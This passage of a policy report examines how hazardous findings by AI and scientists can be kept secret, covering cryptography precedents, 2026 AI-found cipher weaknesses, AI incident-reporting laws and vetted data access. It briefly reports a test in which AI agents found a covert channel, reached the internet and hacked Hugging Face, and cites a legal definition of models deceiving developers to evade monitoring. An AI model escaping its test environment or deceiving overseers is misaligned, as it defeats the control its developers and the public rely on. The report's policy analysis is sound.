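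Davida was the study group's only dissenter. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be the first step towards a compulsory one. The NSA, by contrast, thought the scheme was too weak. It disliked reviewing papers that journal referees were already reading, and feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through. It expected that risk to grow as companies brought more researchers into the field.

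### Export controls and *Bernstein*

In the 1990s the government went back to compulsion, using export controls to limit the spread of strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge in California held that computer source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. A federal appeals panel agreed, two to one, in 1999, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt way to reach a judge. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government loosened its rules in early 2000, and the larger panel never ruled.

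*Bernstein*, like the *Progressive* case, therefore left no binding appellate precedent. But it suggests that a court would closely scrutinize a system in which officials could refuse permission to publish without giving clear reasons or answering to a judge. The 1981 scheme avoided this problem because it was voluntary.

### The findings of 2026

The breakthrough the NSA had feared in 1982 eventually came from companies that reported it themselves. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

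The two companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

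Other parts of the story rest on unnamed sources, mainly those in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | AI companies privately tell officials about unexpectedly fast progress | VandeHei, no named source |
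| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One anonymous source in Geo News |
| November | Google's cryptography research almost stops | Anonymous sources in Geo News |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that companies have disclosed discoveries | Official statements |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm separate findings | Joint company statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA has proposed rules for future work | Anonymous sources in Geo News |

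On 2 December, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint notice that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics from the methods with the newly found weaknesses.

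Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the AI developers, supported the move that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

### What a vague warning gives away

The notices named no affected system, but the NSA's guidance also listed several encryption methods for operators to find and remove. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the agency did not say these methods were broken, and that none is currently approved for national security systems. Outsiders still used the list to guess where the weakness lay. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, added to the speculation with a post that said "we were briefed on something" and named types of encryption to distrust (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum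 Cryptography Advisory*).

In Bostrom's terms, the companies had protected the data, but the warnings created an attention hazard. Other researchers now knew that there was something to find and roughly where to look. This was probably unavoidable, because officials could not ask the whole country to replace its encryption without giving a reason.

The lack of detail also created problems for defenders. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed replacement that breaks important systems. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, issued one short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian understands that outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. If so, the people best able to correct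 false rumours could not do so without breaking that promise.

Anthropic did publish its papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. It released them on 30 November, after sharing them with the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. Publishing them let other experts check the work at little risk. The unpublished weaknesses affect systems that people still depend on, which is a reasonable ground for treating them differently. But outsiders have to take the companies' and the government's word for how serious those weaknesses are.

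### The pauses and the proposed rules

Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei agrees that the administration asked but says it is unclear whether every company complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the New York Times had earlier reported both the request to OpenAI and Anthropic and the agency's wish to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with it. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. Some kind of request is likely because three news organisations reported one, though their sources may overlap.

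Geo News reports that the NSA is also considering rules for future work. The rules would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and would let the agency see any significant code-breaking findings first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that they are adding such limits, but neither has confirmed the other two proposals.

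Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The legal basis is also unclear. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and ordinary classification requires the government to own or control the information. A company could agree to give the government control over its findings in return for cooperation or classified help. Officials could then classify the findings, and the voluntary agreement would lead to the binding secrecy that Davida predicted.

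Clearances would be especially awkward for companies with foreign staff. One source said that some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose the right to read their own work once it was classified. Companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to American employees, and so might lose some of the people best able to judge a finding.

VandeHei describes a broader system in which the NSA examines unreleased AI models and sometimes slows their release. He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but calls the government's approach smart and proactive. Outsiders don't know which models officials stopped or why, so they can't tell whether the system prevents serious harm or just delays useful products.

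### Altman, Goldwasser and the case for slowing down

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended government control in this field. On a podcast released on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case". He thought the government was right to decide how such work is done, who sees the results and when.

There are good reasons for this. A company can tell that a cipher is weak but may not know which military systems still use it or whether a foreign government has already noticed the weakness. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A pause leaves less to steal while organisations replace vulnerable systems.

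Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts part of this and supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it for decades and failed, and slowing honest researchers, she argues, does not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Goldwasser is an MIT professor who shared computing's Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in continued cryptography research, although her argument does not depend on it.

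The events of 2026 support Goldwasser on one important point, since the government could warn people in December only because the companies had been looking for weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument against slowing research in their joint statement, which suggests that they were not enthusiastic about a long pause.

How much a pause achieves depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only about 90 days. Those estimates are for models in general, and the gap in code-breaking may be larger or smaller. If 90 days is roughly right, foreign models could reach the same level by early spring 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their encryption in the first half of that year. The federal deadlines described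 by Matishak and Martin run from 2030 to 2035, so most government systems would still be exposed.

This supports a short pause, long enough to secure the findings and warn the most important users, but is a poor argument for one that lasts until everybody has upgraded. Soghoian goes further. He told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and he expects the whole effort to fail because foreign companies will carry on.

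The NSA's two roles create another problem, because a first look at every finding would give the country's main code-breaking agency a chance to exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. In this case the agency did issue a public warning, and VandeHei reports that it came sooner than the companies had expected. A reporting rule would be easier to trust if another body, such as NIST, received the findings at the same time.

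### What carries over to biology and chemistry

Keeping a cryptographic weakness secret does relatively little harm because organisations can protect themselves by moving to the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail. This protection is incomplete, since adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and upgrading can't protect messages they have already copied. But the new standards exist, and the government had set deadlines for adopting them before the companies' findings became public.

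No such replacement can protect people from a dangerous virus or poison. A vaccine takes time to develop, test and give to enough people. Defenders also tend to need the finding itself. In Case B, vaccine designers would want to know which change to the virus the university had predicted. In Case A, doctors and chemical suppliers cannot prepare for a specific poison unless someone tells them about it. General measures such as better ventilation, protective equipment and disease surveillance come closest to the new encryption standards, because they can help without anyone revealing the finding. However, they offer only partial protection, and most countries have no deadline for adopting them.

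Wallerstein thought that the voluntary scheme suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers and few problem papers, and because the NSA understood the work and used it. In biology and chemistry, the US government lacks organisation more than expertise. It employs many virologists and toxicologists in its health agencies and military laboratories, but no single office has the job of receiving a private finding, judging it and agreeing with its discoverer on what to withhold. The review body in the 2026 gain-of-function policy is for research that seeks federal money.

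Such an office would find it harder to judge the findings it received. Mathematicians can often check a claimed weakness in a cipher safely, on paper or on a small example. Testing the prediction in Case B would mean making the virus, and testing the list in Case A would mean making the poisons. Officials would therefore have to negotiate over findings that might be wrong.

It would have one advantage over the NSA. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so an American agency would have no lawful reason to keep a virus or poison as a weapon. Scientists might therefore trust it more, provided it did not share their findings with people who wanted to study them for other secret purposes.

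The company in Case A would be fairly easy to work with. It gains little from publishing its list and might welcome advice on storing or deleting it, if it knew whom to call. The university in Case B wants to publish, so the 1981 scheme is a closer model. An agency could offer a quick review with written reasons and an appeal to a panel it did not control. For this to work, vaccine designers would also need access to whatever the university left out.

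Nobody can negotiate with the unknown user in Case C, or with a foreign user who finds one of the cryptographic weaknesses. Organisations that have already moved to the new standards would be protected from the cryptographic attack, but people exposed to the altered virus would still need a vaccine.

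## Reporting duties and vetted access at AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography. A reporting duty would make such warnings compulsory, and it could apply as soon as an AI system makes a finding, before anyone drafts a paper or patent application. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make AI developers report some harmful incidents, but these laws leave out most discoveries. Developers also have their own safety rules. Scientists have begun to use vetted access for findings that defenders need to see, releasing sensitive data or tools only to people whose identity and purpose have been verified.

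### What counts as an incident

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this results in death or injury.
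2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

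A hazardous finding could easily create such a risk, but the developer has nothing to report until harm follows. If a model worked out a new nerve agent during ordinary research, the duty to report would begin only after somebody had used it. SB 53's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life applies only to events that already qualify as incidents. The fourth kind of incident requires deception but no injury, so it might cover a model that hid a poison from its developer but would not cover one that wrote the formula in a shared folder.

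New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines incidents in almost the same words. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), describes one way to comply. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition is broader than the American ones because a single death is enough and the model's role can be indirect, but it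 still covers only harm that has already happened.

Europe's reporting rules are slightly more open to interpretation. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open. A cautious developer could report a dangerous discovery anyway, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

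| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dangerous discovery reportable by itself? | No | No | Probably not |
| Who receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| Main deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms |
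| Are reports confidential? | Yes, exempt from the public records law | Yes, exempt from the public records law | Yes, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules |

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the two shortest European deadlines. The Commission's power to enforce the European rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

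An incident in July 2026 showed how high California's reporting threshold is. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, with the safeguards that normally block such activity turned off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Narayan (2026) in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. California said that this did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. By that standard, a developer would not have to report an unused list of poisons either.

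OpenAI, which had disclosed the hack itself, then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposed wording, quoted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), covers "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That would include a repeat of the hack but not the discovery of a new virus or poison. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026). His order cannot change the statute's definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to add such discoveries.

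### Summaries of internal risk

Another duty in the same laws fits hazardous findings better. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Internal use matters because, as Narayan points out, developers often run more advanced models internally than they release to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

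The laws do not clearly require a developer whose research model has found a new nerve agent to mention it in the next summary, though the developer would have good reason to. A summary could describe the general chance that a model will help make weapons and leave out the weapon it had just designed. Three months between summaries is also a long time if other people are close to the same result.

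The officials who receive these summaries may not be qualified to judge chemistry or virology, since California's office handles emergencies and New York's is part of a financial regulator. New York's law lets its office share both incident reports and internal-risk summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows sharing of incident reports and whistleblower reports, but doesn't mention sharing the summaries. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, which may make officials reluctant to consult a toxicologist outside the office.

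New York's confidentiality clause appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-risk reports made under section 1421 of the Act from public disclosure, but developers must send those reports under section 1422. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, but a developer deciding how much to write about a hazardous finding would want the reference corrected first.

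Narayan proposes that states share confidential AI reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could save a developer from explaining the same danger to several states, but it would also put copies in more offices and raise the risk of a leak. Developers could avoid most of that risk by reporting that a finding exists, what kind of harm it could cause and who holds it, without describing the finding itself. California's incident form requires only "a short and plain statement".

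The laws do not require developers to publish dangerous details. SB 53 requires public reports on new models, but a developer may redact them to protect public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as safety allows, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that had found a new weapon would risk breaking the law by publicly claiming that its models could not design one.

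### Who would know about a missing report

Enforcement is weak even for events that are clearly reportable. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI regulation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and suspicion. This would be a bigger problem for hazardous findings than for hacks, because a finding stored on a company's server has no victim who might notice it.

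An employee could report the finding instead. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes a safety tester but may not include a chemist who happens to read a troubling output. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the statute, but this helps little when discovering a poison is not a breach.

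The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine if it doesn't. New York is still building its oversight and enforcement capacity. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight office in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

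Supporters of SB 53 describe it as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach because AI changes so fast that early rules may be ineffective, but they add that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The argument is reasonable for most AI risks but weaker for hazardous findings, because a law that excludes them will produce no evidence about how often they occur.

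The American laws also leave out specialised models, because they cover only models with broad training data and general abilities that exceed the computing threshold. They therefore exclude both the toxicity software that Urbina and colleagues repurposed in 2022 to design toxic molecules and a typical model trained on DNA. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but its task is to keep the definition current with the most advanced general models, so it may well leave specialised ones out.

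SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A secrecy agreement of the kind the National Security Agency reportedly wants for cryptography could therefore override the duty to inform California.

### Federal research under the Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to create a platform on which AI agents test hypotheses, run workflows and direct experiments in robotic laboratories. Biotechnology is one of its priority fields. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), mentions classification three times, in connection with the datasets users can reach, the platform's security, and outside partners who work on it. It has no rule on when to classify a result and assigns nobody to check what the experiments produce.

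The general rules fill part of this gap. A national laboratory's results, unlike the company's list in Case A, meet the ownership-or-control condition for classification, so an official with classification authority could classify a dangerous result if someone noticed it. Any result about nuclear weapons would be Restricted Data from the start.

The government's control over results from outside partners is less certain. The order requires the Energy Secretary to set clear policies on who owns inventions, "including innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". Officials probably had patents and profits in mind, but if those policies leave a finding entirely under a partner's control, the government may lose the power to classify it. A contract could solve this by giving the government control over results that meet an agreed definition of danger. The order also requires careful vetting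 of everyone who uses the platform. This reduces the risk that the wrong person sees a result, but it does not determine what vetted users may publish.

### What the developers' own rules cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that links a model's abilities to safeguards. All three treat biological and chemical weapons as a main concern.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including classifiers, separate AI systems that scan conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "High" level for models that could help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and a "Critical" level for models that could help experts develop highly dangerous new ones. Models at the High level need safeguards before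 release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets similar "critical capability levels". In the 2025 versions, the company said it aimed to inform governments if a model reached such a level and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

These frameworks assess how a model could help a dangerous user, but give much less guidance on what to do after a model produces something dangerous for an honest user. None of the three, in the versions published in 2025, sets out steps for handling a hazardous finding, including who in the company may read it, whether to delete or keep it, which officials to call, and when to warn the people at risk. The system cards of 2026 likewise assess the model's ability to help with novel weapons, not the particular results it has produced.

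This is partly because the frameworks date from a time when models mostly repeated or combined what people already knew. Blocking an answer makes sense for a question about a known poison, because the poison is in the literature whatever the company does. If a model invents a new poison, the company may hold the only record of it, and its decisions about storing and disclosing that record matter more than its filters. The filters may also be off. In the July hack, OpenAI had disabled safeguards for the test, and a company's own chemists might need the same exemption to do useful work.

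A developer could fix this by adding a short procedure to its framework. The procedure would have some legal force, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act make large developers comply with the frameworks they publish. The attorney general could seek a penalty from a company that promised to report hazardous findings and then withheld one. For the same reason, a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less. According to Constantin, OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, which gave it an opportunity to add such a procedure.

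Developers have a conflict of interest when they judge hazardous findings from their own models. Such a finding is evidence that a model is more dangerous than the developer may have told customers and regulators. The developer also has a product to release, and can avoid trouble by concluding that the result is probably wrong or already known. An outside reviewer would have less reason to reach that conclusion, but would need to see the finding.

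### The Wittmann disclosure

The best worked example of vetted access comes from DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins in ways that some of this software failed to flag. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

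The Microsoft researchers who started the project in 2023 handled the result much as security experts handle a flaw in widely used software, telling the people who could fix it before telling the public. DNA suppliers, makers of screening software, biosecurity specialists and government officials learned of the problem in confidence. The software makers developed and distributed patches that improved detection but did not make it perfect. The paper appeared about two years after the project began.

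Other scientists would need the data and code to check the work or improve on it. The researchers gave both to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which holds them in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes limits on sharing. IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and the arrangement includes a way to transfer it to another trusted body if IBBIS closes.

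*Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication. Nobody managed to build such an access channel for the H5N1 papers in 2012. The Microsoft team also gave IBBIS an endowment meant to fund storage and review permanently.

Several features made this case easier than most. There are few important DNA suppliers and software makers, they already had an industry group, and they could repair the flaw with an update. The researchers were looking for the flaw, understood it from the start, and had the backing of one of the world's richest companies. A university laboratory that made an equally dangerous discovery by accident would have no endowment to offer IBBIS, which has no duty to take its data.

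The arrangement also has conflicts of interest. People from DNA suppliers and screening companies, who may gain from tighter screening, helped write the paper, as did one person from IBBIS itself. This was hard to avoid, since those people knew how the software worked and had to repair it, but it meant that some of the first people to judge the danger had a stake in the outcome. A committee that later decides who may check their claims should be independent of them.

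Fairness is harder to secure. A reviewer can quickly confirm the identity of a professor at a famous university. Checking a researcher at a small public laboratory in a poorer country, or one with no institution, takes more work, and that researcher may look riskier. Reviewers who want to avoid a disastrous mistake will tend to refuse less familiar applicants, some of whom may work in the laboratories closest to an outbreak. Written reasons for refusals, a right of appeal, as in the 1981 cryptography scheme, and committee members from more countries would help.

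Vetted access can also apply to models. In 2025, OpenAI announced a programme to give selected life-science institutions less restricted versions of its models, and Anthropic exempts some approved customers from its biological filters. These programmes let vaccine designers work without constant refusals. But each company decides which of its own customers get access, and it could favour those who pay more or refuse a scientist who works for a rival.

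### Grading data before a model learns from it

Some biosecurity researchers want to intervene earlier, by restricting some of the data used to train biological models. In *Science* in 2026, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed "biosecurity data levels", similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open. Stricter levels would apply to a narrow set of results from which a model could learn how changes to a pathogen make it more dangerous, and researchers would work with the most sensitive data only in secure computing systems.

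The proposal has an advantage over most secrecy rules because officials would not have to recognise each hazardous finding as it appeared. A model trained without the relevant data should be worse at producing such findings. The main difficulty is that published data has already been widely copied, so grading can work well only for new results. Someone must also assign the levels, and the data that best predicts a dangerous change is often the most valuable for developing a vaccine.

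Evo 2 is an open-weight model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and one of the genome models that King and colleagues used to design phages. Its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. As they intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. But the viral sequences remain in public databases, and anyone who downloads the model can train it further on them. The exclusion therefore hinders misuse by unskilled users much more than misuse by a capable group.

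### Cases A and B: discoverers who could be reached

The drug company in Case A has probably never trained a frontier model, so neither American reporting law applies to it. If it searched for compounds with a commercial model, the model's developer might have blocked the request. The developer might also have approved the company for less restricted access, since predicting toxicity is a normal part of making safe drugs. In that case, the developer could see a list of new poisons in its logs and still have no incident to report. If an AI developer ran the search itself, the list would belong in its internal-risk summary. This is the only version of Case A in which a state official might learn about the list.

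Vetted access would not help the company much, because few outsiders need its list. Chemistry also has no established counterpart to IBBIS to review the list and share parts of it with doctors or chemical suppliers.

These laws also do not cover the university in Case B. It has not trained a model of the necessary size, and New York expressly exempts academic research on AI models at its accredited universities. Yet the university could follow the example of the Wittmann disclosure, which is better than full publication or silence. It could warn vaccine designers and public health laboratories in confidence, ask DNA suppliers to watch for suspicious orders, and later publish a paper that leaves out the specific change to the virus. A body such as IBBIS could hold the omitted details.

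This would only partly solve the problem. A new vaccine can take far longer than the update software makers used to fix their screening tools, so either secrecy would have to last longer or defenders would be less prepared. Tiered access to the data also does nothing to contain the paper's main idea. All of it depends on the consent of the researchers, who want credit for their discovery and could lose it if a competing group published first while they waited for a committee.

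### Case C: controls that don't need a name

No reporting duty helps with the unknown user in Case C. The developer of an open-weight model receives no record of what people do with their own copies. Even if the developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply, it can report only incidents it has discovered. The user will not apply to IBBIS for access either, because they have already produced the finding that IBBIS would guard.

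Two of the other controls can affect this user even if nobody knows the user's identity. If the model's developer left dangerous viral data out of training, as the Evo 2 team did, the user may never get the result, or may need skills and data they lack. A user who wanted to turn the prediction into a virus might also have to order DNA, and a supplier's screening software could flag the order. The screening patches that followed the Wittmann disclosure thus protect against some people who will never read the paper. But the patches only work if suppliers choose to screen, and a determined user would look for one that doesn't.

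## How long a dangerous finding stays secret

Wittmann and colleagues kept the flaw in DNA-screening software confidential for about two years, and software makers used the time to fix it. Secrecy orders, redaction and private agreements can at best give defenders time to act before attackers learn of a danger. That time can run out even without a leak or theft, because someone else may make the same finding independently.

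The argument that AI will shorten this time has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Secrecy helps only while few people hold the finding.
2. More capable searchers rediscover a finding sooner.
3. AI multiplies the number of capable searchers.
4. Secrecy therefore buys less time.

The conclusion is probably right, but every premise has exceptions. For instance, who holds a finding can matter more than how many people do. When Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, the duplication itself did little harm because both companies kept quiet. It would be much worse if a hostile state had the same finding. Even if one did, secrecy could keep the finding from criminals and terrorists who might never have discovered it themselves.

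### The half-life of a secret

A simple model assumes that outsiders have the same constant chance of rediscovering each secret. If they rediscover a share r of the remaining secrets each year, the hazard rate is h = −ln(1 − r), and the share still secret after t years is e^(−ht). The half-life, the time it takes outsiders to rediscover half the secrets, is ln 2 / h.

The best data come from software flaws. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. A private group had built them between 2002 and 2016, using flaws that had no public fix. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock, which gives a hazard rate of 0.059 per year and a half-life of about 12 years.

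Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties reported the same serious flaw in four widely used pieces of software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Their first version put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). At 20% a year, half of the flaws would be rediscovered in about three years. They then found that some of Chrome's duplicates came from automated testing or from one person reporting twice. The corrected rate was 12.7% overall, at which half would be rediscovered in about five years, though Android's rate was still 21.9%.

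Ten times as many searchers, equally good and working independently, would multiply the hazard rate by ten and divide the half-life by ten.

| Share found in a year | Half-life | Half-life at ten times the hazard | Share found in a year at ten times the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 12 years | 14 months | 44% |
| 12.7% | 5 years | 6 months | 74% |
| 20% | 3 years | 4 months | 89% |

Five years is a better starting point than twelve. Ablon and Bogart followed 127 of the exploits individually and estimated a median life of about five years and an average of 6.9. If the chance of discovery is constant over time, that average implies that outsiders find about 13.5% of the remaining exploits each year, close to the corrected figure from Herr and colleagues. The 5.7% figure is lower, probably in part because the stock used to calculate it included flaws that had disappeared when programmers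 rewrote the code, and others whose status was unknown.

A constant rediscovery rate fitted the RAND data reasonably well, but rediscovery may be fastest at the start. In the Chrome and Android records, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is partly because people have little reason to report a flaw after a fix is out, but some of the pattern is probably real, because searchers find the easy flaws first. A secret that survives its first few months is therefore probably hard to find, and should last longer than a constant rate would predict.

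These numbers come from software, so they are only an analogy for biology and chemistry. Thousands of people search the same browser code for flaws, often for a reward, and can test an idea in minutes. Far fewer people search for dangerous changes to a virus, and their experiments take weeks, which should make rediscovery slower. On the other hand, a software flaw disappears once everyone installs the fix, while a poison remains dangerous, so others have longer to rediscover it. The software data also leave out everyone who found a flaw and told nobody, so the true rediscovery rates are higher than the measured ones.

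### Fission and public-key cryptography

The discovery of nuclear fission became public in January 1939, before anyone had tried to restrict it. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that if a splitting uranium atom released spare neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might follow. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was working on the same question in Paris, to propose that physicists keep such results secret. Szilard and Enrico Fermi held back their own papers in New York. Joliot-Curie's team published in March anyway, and the New York group followed in April. That month, German scientists wrote to their government about the military uses of uranium.

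Restraint worked better once the war had begun. In 1940, American physicists set up a voluntary committee to advise journals on fission papers, and a paper Louis Turner submitted that May did not appear until 1946. Fermi also withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would suit a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on scarce heavy water, though historians disagree about how much this hindered them.

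The American committee protected its data, but the halt in publication revealed that there was something to hide. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project. An AI company could reveal that it has something to hide in the same way today if it abruptly stopped publishing in one field, or if its model began refusing questions on one narrow topic.

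Public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, is a purer case of rediscovery. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised around 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea in 1976, and Rivest, Adleman and their colleague Adi Shamir, at MIT, found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ did not publicly acknowledge its earlier work until 1997.

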